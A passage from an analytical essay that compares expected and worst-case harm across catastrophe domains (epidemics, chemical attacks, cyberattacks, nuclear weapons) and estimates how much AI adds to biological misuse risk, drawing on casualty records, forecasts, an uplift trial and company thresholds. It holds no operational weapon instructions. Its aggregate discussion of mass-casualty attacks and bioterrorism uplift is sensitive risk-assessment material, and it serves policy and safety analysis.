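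Data on economic disasters seem to support Nordhaus, though he appears to misstate one threshold. He collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and fitted a power law to the largest. For a power law in 1/C, the average of C^(−η) is finite only if the tail exponent is greater than η. His main estimate of the exponent is 4.22, well above the usual η of 2. He concludes that even with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, but on the exceedance curve the threshold would be 3. This looks like the confusion between exponents described earlier, because he states the condition for the density but plots the exceedance curve.

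The main estimate still holds after the correction, but the result for the most extreme cases is weaker. For the 30 largest falls in a sample covering periods of 5 to 25 years, the exponent is 2.31 with an error of 0.43, so it isn't clearly above 2. He also warns that his ten-year periods overlap, which makes the errors for the main sample look smaller than they are.

The theorem contains no policies, and this is the objection most relevant to setting priorities. Nordhaus imagines asteroids so large that nothing could stop them. They might dominate the expected loss and still be irrelevant to any decision, because no available policy changes their probability. Similarly, a domain could rank first on both expected and maximum harm because of events that nobody can prevent, and its rank would then be a poor guide to where money does the most good.

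Weitzman (2011) returned to the dispute in a symposium that also included articles by Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck. He wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus's criticisms weaken the mathematics more than the ideas. They give good reasons to doubt that the loss is infinite, but a finite loss still depends on an assumed limit.

### Does agreement between the rules confirm the ranking?

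When α is well below 1, expected harm and the maximum both depend on the cap, which comes from outside the data. Even if they put the same domain first, neither is a good check on the other, because they rely on the same evidence.

Suppose B's events are 50 times as frequent as A's in the example above. If A's cap is eight billion, A ranks first on both maximum and expected harm. If the cap is 100 million, A still has the higher maximum, but B has the higher expected harm. The two rankings agree in the first case because of the assumed cap, and nothing in either domain's record would show if that assumption were wrong.

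Both rules can also produce the same wrong ranking. If two pandemic-class domains have the same exponent and event rate, and an analyst caps one at eight billion deaths and the other at one billion, both rules rank the domain with the higher cap first. If the analyst has the caps the wrong way round, both rankings are wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

A defender of the argument could answer that agreement is meant to settle a disagreement about values, not to provide evidence about the world. Two people who share beliefs about caps, exponents and event rates can choose the same priorities even if they prefer different rules. This is correct and useful, but it doesn't help people who disagree about the caps.

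The best reply is that some comparisons don't need the unobserved extreme. Corral points out that one of the 72 epidemics in the record, the Black Death, killed about 138 million people, so an epidemic that reaches 1,000 deaths has roughly a 1-in-72 chance of becoming that large, without any fitted curve. He cautions that the incomplete record makes this figure unreliable too. But the recorded average of 4.9 million deaths per epidemic, 1.9 million of which come from the Black Death, is about 700 times domain B's mean of 6,800. For 1485 to 2000, after the Black Death, the average is still about 2.8 million, or 400 times B's. At that ratio, if one epidemic occurs per decade, B would need about 40 events a year, each killing at least 1,000 people, to overtake epidemics on expected harm.

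This reply is strong when comparing natural epidemics with a domain that has a low cap. The observed epidemics are large enough to rank first on both rules unless the other domain's events are extremely common. The reply is much weaker for two pandemic-class domains, because their order may depend on events larger than any in the record. It is also hard to apply to biological misuse with AI, because the 72 epidemics are a record of deaths from natural diseases, and there is no comparable record for engineered ones.

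## Where do chemical attacks and other limited harms fall in the two rankings?

Of the real domains, chemical attack comes closest to the hypothetical one with a cap of 20,000 deaths. A physical constraint keeps its cap low.

### Why chemical harm has a limit

A toxic chemical doesn't reproduce, so after a release the amount can only fall as it spreads out and breaks down. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 uses of chemical weapons since prehistory, explains that the effect on each person depends on the dose, route and duration of exposure. Deaths therefore can't exceed the number of people exposed or the number of lethal doses released. Actual tolls are far below the number of lethal doses because most of the chemical never reaches anybody.

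Releasing ten times as much of a chemical raises the limit on deaths tenfold. The limit for an infection depends instead on how many people it can reach and how they respond. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. Starting with ten times as many cases makes the epidemic reach the same size only three or four rounds sooner.

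Some biological weapons cause limited harm, as chemical weapons do, rather than harm that spreads. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 123 biological events involving non-state groups between 1990 and 2020. Of these, 51 involved ricin and 13 botulinum toxin, which are poisons made by living things, and 18 involved anthrax, which doesn't normally pass from one person to another. So about two-thirds of the biological events involved agents whose harm is limited in the way a chemical's is. Only some biological misuse could cause a pandemic, and a category that combines chemical and biological threats, like OpenAI's, contains two very different tails.

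### Four large events

Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020), in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, give police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports for the nerve-agent attack of March 1995. Most of the injuries were mild. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 deaths, 54 people with severe injuries, 980 with moderate ones and more than 5,000 others who sought help.

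The other three events killed far more people, and their tolls are less certain. Honeyman and colleagues put the 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja at about 5,000 deaths and 10,000 injuries, though other estimates of the deaths start at about 3,200. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta* (Alhaffar, Zarzar and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 1,300 deaths for that attack, near Damascus, and notes that reports differ. An early French government count found at least 281 deaths, and the US government reported 1,429.

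Deaths from the 1984 accident at Bhopal, when a pesticide plant leaked toxic gas into the Indian city, are the hardest to count. Official figures run from about 3,800 to 5,300. Campaigners also count people who died of their injuries over the following decades, and put the toll above 20,000.

| Event | Deaths | Injuries | Is the death toll disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 (accident) | 3,800 to more than 20,000 | more than 500,000 | Yes, by a factor of five or more |
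| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | about 10,000 | Yes |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 12 or 13 | about 6,200 | Hardly |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 281 to 1,429 | thousands | Yes, by a factor of five |

Injuries outnumbered deaths by nearly 500 to one in the Tokyo attack but by only two or three to one in the Halabja attack, so a ranking depends heavily on whether it counts injuries. Halabja meets OpenAI's threshold of thousands killed or gravely injured. Tokyo doesn't meet it if only the 54 severe cases count, but would easily do so if every reported injury counted.

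Even mild poisoning can have lasting effects. Sugiyama and colleagues studied 747 survivors of the Tokyo attack who answered yearly questionnaires between 2000 and 2009. Almost 80% had tired eyes, and 35% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, with little sign of improvement over the decade. These survivors were only 12% of the total, and people who still felt ill may have been more likely to answer. But a ranking by deaths leaves out this harm, and it probably understates the harm from chemical attacks more than the harm from most other domains.

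### A range for the cap

The cap on deaths from a single chemical release cannot be lower than the largest confirmed toll, which is about 5,000 at Halabja, or more than 20,000 on the highest estimates for Bhopal. A defensible range for the cap is 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The lower end is twice the Halabja toll, and the upper end is twenty times that toll and up to five times the highest common estimates for Bhopal.

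The upper end is a judgement, and like every other cap in the earlier examples, it is weak because nobody has seen an event of that size. But the physical argument makes it more trustworthy than a cap on pandemics. To go from 100,000 deaths to 100 million, a chemical release would have to give a lethal dose to a thousand times as many people, whereas an epidemic can grow by that factor in ten more rounds of infection without anyone doing anything further.

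Long campaigns by states have exceeded this range. Honeyman and colleagues report 90,000 deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War and 30,000 in the Iran-Iraq War. Their 121 entries total 2.9 million deaths, most of them in the Nazi extermination camps, where a state used gas against captive people for years. As with wars, the cap depends on what counts as one event. If a whole campaign counts as one event, the cap on chemical harm is in the millions. For misuse by individuals and small groups, a single release is the more natural unit, and the range above applies to single releases.

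### Why do nineteen attacks have such a heavy tail?

One published result appears to contradict this. When Clauset and colleagues sorted their terrorism database by weapon, they estimated a density exponent of 1.5 for the 19 chemical or biological attacks, equivalent to an α of about 0.5. For the 4,869 attacks with explosives, α was 1.52. On these figures, chemical and biological attacks have a much heavier tail than bombings, and one at least as heavy as that of epidemics.

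If a power law with an α of 0.5 starts at one casualty and has no cap, one attack in a thousand would harm more than a million people, and one in 90,000 would harm everyone alive. These rates are not credible for chemical weapons, so it must be wrong to extend the power law this far.

These figures count injuries as well as deaths, which is part of the explanation. Across the whole database, about 31% of casualties died, but in Tokyo only about 0.2% did. The tail can therefore reach thousands when measured in casualties but only a dozen when measured in deaths.

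Most of the casualties in the set also come from one attack. The average of 274 casualties per attack implies about 5,208 in all, and the Tokyo attack accounts for 5,012 of them. The other 18 attacks share the remaining 196, so none of them can have had more than 179. Sugiyama and colleagues report that an earlier attack by the group behind the Tokyo attack, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killed eight people and injured about 660, so the set must either omit that attack or list it with a much smaller toll.

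Clauset and colleagues, who date the attack to 1998, themselves call the Tokyo figure "erroneously high". Whether it is too high depends on what counts as an injury. The police received more reports than the database records, but Byers's severe and moderate cases total only about 1,000.

But correcting the figure wouldn't solve the puzzle. Reducing Tokyo from 5,012 casualties to 1,000 would hardly change α, because the fit uses the logarithm of each toll. A rough calculation from the published exponent suggests that dropping the attack altogether would raise α only to about 0.6. Without the attack, the average would change far more, falling from 274 casualties to 11.

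A more basic problem is that the fit starts at one casualty for chemical and biological attacks and at 49 for explosives. The chemical and biological exponent so mostly reflects how attacks that harm one person compare with attacks that harm ten or a hundred. Comparing the two exponents is therefore weak evidence of which weapon has the heavier tail at large sizes. With 19 events and a standard error of 0.2, α could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

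Finally, the set combines chemical and biological attacks, which may have very different caps on casualties. We can't tell from these 19 events whether the biological attacks belong to a tail that reaches into the millions, or where the chemical tail stops. An α of 0.5 may well be a fair description of attacks with up to a few hundred casualties, but those attacks are too small for a cap of 20,000 to show up in the data.

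The rarity of chemical and biological attacks matters more than their heavier tail. If we combine each fit with its number of attacks, explosives produce more attacks above any given size up to about 6,700 casualties, which is larger than any attack in the data. (Moving the chemical and biological α up or down by one standard error puts the crossing at 58,000 or 1,600.) Chemical and biological attacks would be more frequent only at sizes where the physical limit may already apply.

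Clauset and Woodard reached a similar result for deaths. They estimated the chance that at least one attack with a given type of weapon would kill 2,749 people or more between 1968 and 2007. The estimate was 37% for explosives and 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons, the latter with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. The intervals for the two estimates are wide but don't overlap. They explain that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at all sizes, which outweighs their heavy tail.

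### How common would chemical attacks have to be?

The next table applies the frequency condition to the range of chemical caps, with an exponent of 0.6 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths in both domains.

| Cap on a chemical event, deaths | Mean deaths per chemical event | Times as frequent as pandemic-class events, if their cap is 8 billion | The same, if their cap is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
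| 5,000 | 3,300 | 442 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 4,800 | 302 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 6,800 | 212 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 14,300 | 101 | 17 |

Within the proposed range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, chemical events would have to be between 17 and about 300 times as frequent. Uncertainty about the pandemic cap changes this ratio more than uncertainty about the chemical cap does.

Tin and colleagues found 434 chemical events by non-state groups between 1990 and 2020, or 14 a year, but that figure includes plots and threats as well as attacks. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, used a different database and found 353 incidents, or about seven a year. Incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. States have also carried out many chemical attacks. Honeyman and colleagues report 222 confirmed attacks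 in the Syrian civil war alone, nearly all by the government.

Very few of these attacks reached the table's minimum of 1,000 deaths. The 434 events in Tin and colleagues' count killed 965 people in total, about two per event and 31 per year. The Syrian attacks killed at least 1,514. If Ghouta accounts for more than 1,300 of those deaths, the other 221 attacks killed an average of about one person each.

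Bhopal, Halabja and probably Ghouta are the only single chemical releases since 1980 known to have killed at least 1,000 people, or about one every 15 years. Some attacks in the Iran-Iraq War may also belong on the list. Bhopal killed 3,800 people, Halabja 5,000 and Ghouta 1,300, an average of about 3,400. Recorded epidemics from 1485 to 2000 killed an average of about 270,000 people a year. To kill as many, chemical releases of this average size would have to happen about 80 times a year, roughly 1,200 times as often as they do.

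A more inclusive count doesn't change the order. Adding 30,000 deaths in the war between Iran and Iraq, 20,000 at Bhopal, all the Syrian deaths and all those in Tin and colleagues' count gives about 1,200 deaths a year since 1980. That is still less than 0.5% of the figure for epidemics.

Natural epidemics also rank above chemical releases on most versions of the worst case, so the two rules agree on this pair by a wide margin. Epidemics have a higher maximum, and a chemical release can't pass a threshold of one million deaths at any cap in the proposed range. Epidemics also have a higher hundred-year return level. A quarter of recorded epidemics killed at least a million people, so at one epidemic per decade, the hundred-year epidemic kills more than a million. The hundred-year chemical release probably kills thousands.

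Natural epidemics aren't attacks, so the relevant comparison for misuse is deaths from attacks. In Tin and colleagues' count, biological events killed 19 people in 31 years, while chemical events killed 965. A ranking by these deaths would put chemical misuse first by about fifty to one. Biological misuse can rank first only because of the possibility of an attack that starts a pandemic, which has not happened.

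That event could be very unlikely and still match chemical attacks in expected harm. If it would kill 10 million people, a yearly chance of one in 320,000 would add 31 deaths a year to expected harm, as many as all the non-state chemical attacks do. The chance would have to be about one in 8,600 to match the generous count, which includes wars and Bhopal.

We can't tell from the record whether the true chance is above or below these figures. Thirty-one years without such an attack are compatible with any yearly chance from zero to about 9%. But we would need very strong evidence to be confident that the chance is below one in 320,000, and a record this short can't provide it. So biological misuse probably leads on expected harm as well as on the maximum, but this conclusion depends on a judgement about an unseen event and isn't supported by the deaths that attacks have caused so far.

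### Fraud and other frequent small harms

A single case of online fraud can't cost more than its victim owns or can borrow, so fraud ranks near the bottom on any measure of the worst single event. It can still rank high on expected harm because, unlike a pandemic, it happens constantly.

Comparing cyber harm with harm in deadly domains requires putting a dollar value on a life. Anterola and colleagues' range for cyber harm without AI, which assumes that small incidents dominate, starts at $100 billion a year. Even that low end exceeds the harm from chemical events on the generous count, unless a life is valued at more than about $80 million. US agencies use values somewhat above $10 million.

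The order of cyber harm and epidemics depends more on the value placed on a life. Anterola and colleagues' main figure of $500 billion for cyber harm outweighs 270,000 epidemic deaths a year only if a life is valued at less than about $1.9 million. The values US agencies use put epidemics well ahead. A global ranking that used much lower values for people in poor countries could reverse the order, which seems a good reason to be suspicious of such values.

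Stolen money should arguably also count for less than its full amount, because it passes to the thief and isn't lost to the world. The victim's distress and the cost of protection are still real losses. Either way, frequent small harms are the clearest example of a domain that can rank first on expected harm but not on worst-case harm.

### Cyberattacks and shared faults

Cyber losses are mostly financial too, but many of them can have a single cause. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not the losses are related. If they are independent, about ten companies suffer a loss in a typical year, and the total practically never exceeds $300 million. If they all come from a single fault in shared software, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 companies are hit at once and lose $10 billion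 in total, which makes the worst year more than thirty times as bad.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. A defect at any one of them could affect a large share of all users at once. The proposal recommends that insurers consider excluding losses of this kind for now, on the grounds that they are uninsurable. In its worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover.

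The cyber exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 did not settle whether such estimates give too little weight to rare, enormous incidents, but shared faults are a reason to suspect that they do. Shared faults also mean that what counts as one event matters as much here as it does for wars. If one fault leads to 1,000 insurance claims, an insurer can record them as many small losses or group them by cause as a single very large one.

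None of this puts cyberattacks in the same range as pandemics when harm is measured in deaths. An attack on hospitals, water or electricity could kill people, but the number is very uncertain, and there is no long record of such deaths from which to estimate the tail. Cyberattacks could reasonably rank very differently in dollars than in deaths.

### Nuclear weapons

The number and power of the weapons limit the direct harm from nuclear explosions, much as quantity limits the harm from a chemical, because neither spreads from person to person. But the limit is far higher for nuclear weapons. The two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people, which is above the proposed range for a chemical release. Roughly 12,000 warheads exist today, and in models of the famine that could follow a large nuclear war, deaths could reach the billions.

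Nuclear weapons belong with pandemics in the ranking by worst-case harm, even though their harm isn't contagious. A domain's maximum harm can be very high because the harm spreads or because there is a large stock of powerful weapons.

The rate of nuclear events depends heavily on who controls the weapons. Tin and colleagues list 18 nuclear events by non-state groups, with no deaths or injuries. The main risk comes from states, but nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, which is far too little evidence to estimate how often it might happen again. If the chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people were one in a thousand per year, expected harm would be a million deaths a year, nearly four times the recorded figure for epidemics. At one in ten thousand, it would be 100,000 deaths a year, less than the figure for epidemics.

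## What changes when only the harm added by AI is counted?

A list of AI risks should count only the harm that AI adds, which is the harm in a domain with AI minus the harm there would be without it. A domain with enormous total harm, such as nuclear war, could therefore rank near the top of any list of catastrophes but low on a list of AI risks if AI adds almost none of that harm.

Suppose that AI makes epidemics 1% more frequent, and makes attacks of some less deadly kind 50% more frequent.

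| | Events per year without AI | Mean deaths per event | Maximum, deaths | Expected harm without AI, deaths per year | Added harm, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 8 billion | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attacks | 1 | 500 | 20,000 | 500 | 250 |

Epidemics do 20 times as much harm in total as attacks and have a much higher maximum, but AI adds two and a half times as much harm through attacks as through epidemics. The heavy tail of epidemics doesn't change this, because the average of a million deaths already includes it. AI adds more harm through attacks whenever its percentage effect on their frequency is more than 20 times its percentage effect on the frequency of epidemics.

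When AI changes only the event rates, the frequency condition still works, but it applies to added events instead of all events. At an exponent of 0.6, AI adds more expected harm in a domain capped at 20,000 deaths than in one capped at eight billion only if it adds more than 212 times as many events in the first.

### Three routes to added harm

Let λ₀ and m₀ be the event rate and mean severity without AI, and λ₁ and m₁ the same quantities with it. Then

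added harm = λ₁m₁ − λ₀m₀

AI can raise the event rate, because more people try to cause harm or more of them succeed. It can make the tail heavier, so that a larger share of events are very large. Or it can raise the cap, by enabling events that nobody could have caused without it. The next table starts with one event per century, a minimum of 1,000 deaths, an exponent of 0.6 and a cap of 100 million.

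| What AI changes | Expected harm, deaths per year | Added harm, deaths per year | Maximum, deaths | 1,000-year return level, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,500 | 0 | 100 million | 46,000 |
| Event rate doubles | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 million | 147,000 |
| Exponent falls to 0.5 | 6,300 | 3,800 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Cap rises to 1 billion | 6,300 | 3,800 | 1 billion | 46,000 |
| All three | 40,000 | 37,500 | 1 billion | 400,000 |

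The deaths added by each of the three changes alone sum to about 10,000 a year. Making all three changes at once adds almost four times as many, because their effects multiply.

AI raises a domain's worst-case harm only if it makes the largest possible event larger. If we ranked domains by that increase, a domain where AI doubled the number of attacks but left the maximum unchanged would score zero, which seems unacceptable. We could instead rank domains by the largest event that AI might help to cause, but then a domain's worst case would count in full however little AI contributed to it. Worst-case harm is therefore an awkward measure of added harm. Expected harm is easier to use, because we only need to subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it.

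The case for a heavier tail is mostly theoretical. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that is harmless until some quantity, such as the computing power behind it, crosses a threshold and losses jump. The paper derives a tail like that of a power law, but this result depends mostly on its assumptions. Let d be the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to d^(−q), the chance of a loss above y falls as y^(−1/q), so a q of 2 gives an exponent of 0.5. Under this assumption, a system that barely crosses the threshold does the most damage, which is hard to believe. If the loss instead grows as a power of d, it has a power-law tail only if d already has one.

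Insurance provides some evidence for a higher cap. Trout and colleagues think that the upper limit on the severity of AI incidents is rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. But the largest incident on record also tends to grow when incidents become more common. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled and their tail had an exponent of 0.6, the largest one would typically be about ten times larger, with no change in the tail or the cap. A rising record is therefore weak evidence of a change in either until someone corrects for the number of incidents.

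### Do the exponents for natural epidemics apply to attacks?

There is no record of deliberate epidemics, so their severity has to be estimated from other evidence. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses natural pandemics. He studies a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic.

The best argument for borrowing from the record of natural outbreaks is that once a virus is spreading, its toll depends on its biology, the population and the response, regardless of who released it. That record is also longer than any other available.

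Attackers, however, choose their pathogen. Righetti notes that they might pick the virus that is easiest to make, which needn't be the deadliest. He adds that they are trying to do harm, so the mildest outcomes should be less common than in nature. The first consideration lowers the expected death toll and the second raises it, but they may not cancel out. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the natural record implies. He suggests that a virus that deadly may be harder to design on purpose.

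That difference greatly affects the average. Most of the natural distributions that Righetti compared gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the range fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He settled on 2.5 million, for epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. A power law with an exponent of 0.6 gives the same mean if it is capped at about one billion deaths, so his figure amounts to a compromise on how far the tail extends, though he doesn't present it as a cap.

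If every attempt is equally likely to fail, failures reduce the event rate without changing the exponent. If deadlier pathogens are harder to make, failures also make the tail lighter. Suppose that attackers aim for death tolls that follow the natural curve, with an exponent of 0.6, and that each tenfold increase in the intended toll halves the chance of success. The chance of success then falls as x^(−0.3), since 10^0.3 is about 2, and the successful attacks have an exponent of 0.9. With a minimum of 10,000 deaths and a cap of eight billion, their mean toll is about 300,000, compared with 5.7 million on the natural curve. An AI system that removed the extra difficulty would raise the mean about nineteenfold without changing the cap. This is the most plausible way for AI to make a tail heavier, but the natural exponent can't be used to estimate how much heavier AI could make it.

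The natural event rate can't be used here, because it measures how often epidemics start naturally. Righetti has to estimate how many people would try to start one. Judging from past cases, he thinks about two people in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, which gives 0.01 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates. Attempts on the lives of US presidents suggest a rate ten times as high. Some of the forecasters gave answers up to 100 per million, which Righetti considers unreasonably high.

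Public records may also miss most attempts. For ricin, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which would be more than 30 times the public rate.

Attempts may be rare. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread, and a contagious virus could kill an attacker's own supporters. But a person acting alone may have fewer people to protect. Righetti found that almost all the experts he interviewed considered the motive for such an attack exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

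He estimated the chance of avoiding capture and other practical failures by looking at better-documented crimes. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured or killed the president (6%), and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). He put the chance at 65% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 26% for everyone else. Even if the virus is released, he gives it only about a one-in-five chance of killing 10,000 people.

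### From more capable people to more deaths

In Righetti's main AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus rises from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps with planning. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. But the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely than biologists to attempt an attack.

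Even the sevenfold increase depends on Righetti's guess that an easier task would attract twice as many attempts per capable person, except among biologists with doctorates. Multiplying out his central estimates without that guess gives roughly a fourfold increase, so the guess accounts for nearly half of the added risk.

A further scenario has AI, or some other technology, help attackers find more dangerous viruses. This changes severity as well as the rate.

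| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Mean deaths per epidemic | Chance × mean, deaths per year | Righetti's published figure, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI capability | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 3,750 | 2,000 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 26,250 | 14,000 |
| Help with finding viruses as well | 1.3% | 10 million | 130,000 | 52,000 |

In the last scenario, raising only the rate would add 28,750 expected deaths a year, and raising only the severity would add 11,250. Raising both would add 126,250. About two-thirds of that added harm occurs only when both rise, so assessing each capability separately could miss most of it.

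The published figures are lower than the products because they are medians from simulations, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. A median is a poor substitute for a mean here because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, his published ranges imply means of 8,000, 58,000 and 210,000 deaths a year, about four times the medians. The order of the scenarios stays the same, but a comparison with another domain could change.

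One such comparison is between biological attack and cyberattack. Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion for cyberattack, so biological attack ranks higher. But six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's model, and their medians implied only 6,000 added deaths. At the same value per life, that is about $53 billion, which puts cyberattack ahead. Using means instead of medians would put biological attack well ahead on both sets of estimates. The ranking therefore depends on how we summarize the same uncertain forecasts, and it deserves little weight.

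The comparison with chemical attack is less sensitive to assumptions. To add 12,000 deaths a year, AI would have to multiply deaths from non-state chemical attacks, now about 31 a year, nearly 400 times. That would mean three or four extra releases every year, each as deadly as the average of Bhopal, Halabja and Ghouta. Biological misuse still ranks higher unless AI's effect on it is tiny or the baseline risk is far lower than Righetti thinks.

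### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked independently on five tasks that model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

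Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

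Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

So the trial is better evidence against an enormous effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish. With the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval around the main result, from 0.24 to 2.62 times, would allow a success rate of up to 17% with AI. The ten-percentage-point increase in Righetti's scenario is just inside that interval, though his scenario involves a different and more complete task.

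Some features of the trial probably made the work easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to join the separate steps into a complete project. Other features may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

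The trial covers only part of one of the three routes. It measures whether novices succeed more often, which affects the event rate. It does not measure whether AI encourages more people to try, how much it helps trained biologists, or whether it makes the tail heavier or raises the cap.

### What forecasters expected

Before the trial, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

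Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial could use o3 but completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group. An AI's passing the written test therefore looks like weak evidence that novices have become more capable. The experts may have treated it as a sign of wider progress in AI, which could still raise the risk in other ways.

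In a follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

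Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a new trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. The median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. The risk rises much more in Righetti's model, where a ten-point increase among graduates is part of a change that raises it sevenfold. Laboratory accidents could explain part of the difference, because they count as human-caused in the forecasts and novices with AI would hardly affect them.

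These forecasts are probabilities of passing a threshold, so calculating expected harm from them requires an assumption about the tail. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because every such epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. If death tolls above that level follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6, the increase adds about 46,000 expected deaths a year when tolls are capped at 100 million, and about 270,000 when they are capped at eight billion. The experts' agreement on a median of 1.5% doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

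Safeguards may matter more than any of these differences. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk. Anyone ranking domains should therefore state whether they measure added harm before or after safeguards, since a domain with effective safeguards could rank first before them and much lower after.

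### How companies' rules treat severity

OpenAI's condition that a harm must be new is a rough test for added harm, because it covers whether AI makes a difference but not how large the difference is.

Righetti argues that the added risk in his main scenario would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which he cites as $100 billion. His estimate of the added risk is an average that includes the chance that no attack happens. But a single epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would be far above the threshold, however unlikely it was. His comparison therefore replaces OpenAI's threshold for the size of a harm with one for expected harm per year, which is arguably a better rule.

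Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. In a September 2026 document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the higher threshold, CB-2, as the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

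This division roughly matches the routes to added harm. Help with known weapons mostly raises the event rate, because more people can do what experts could already do. Help with new weapons could make the tail heavier or raise the cap. Crossing CB-2 could therefore affect both expected harm and worst-case harm, while crossing CB-1 would affect expected harm but might not change the worst case.

Neither threshold comes with an estimate of expected harm. CB-1 does have a minimum severity, as *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, reports that the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists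 throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification. Either version of CB-2 is easier to test than a death toll, but neither indicates how many people would use the help or how many would die.

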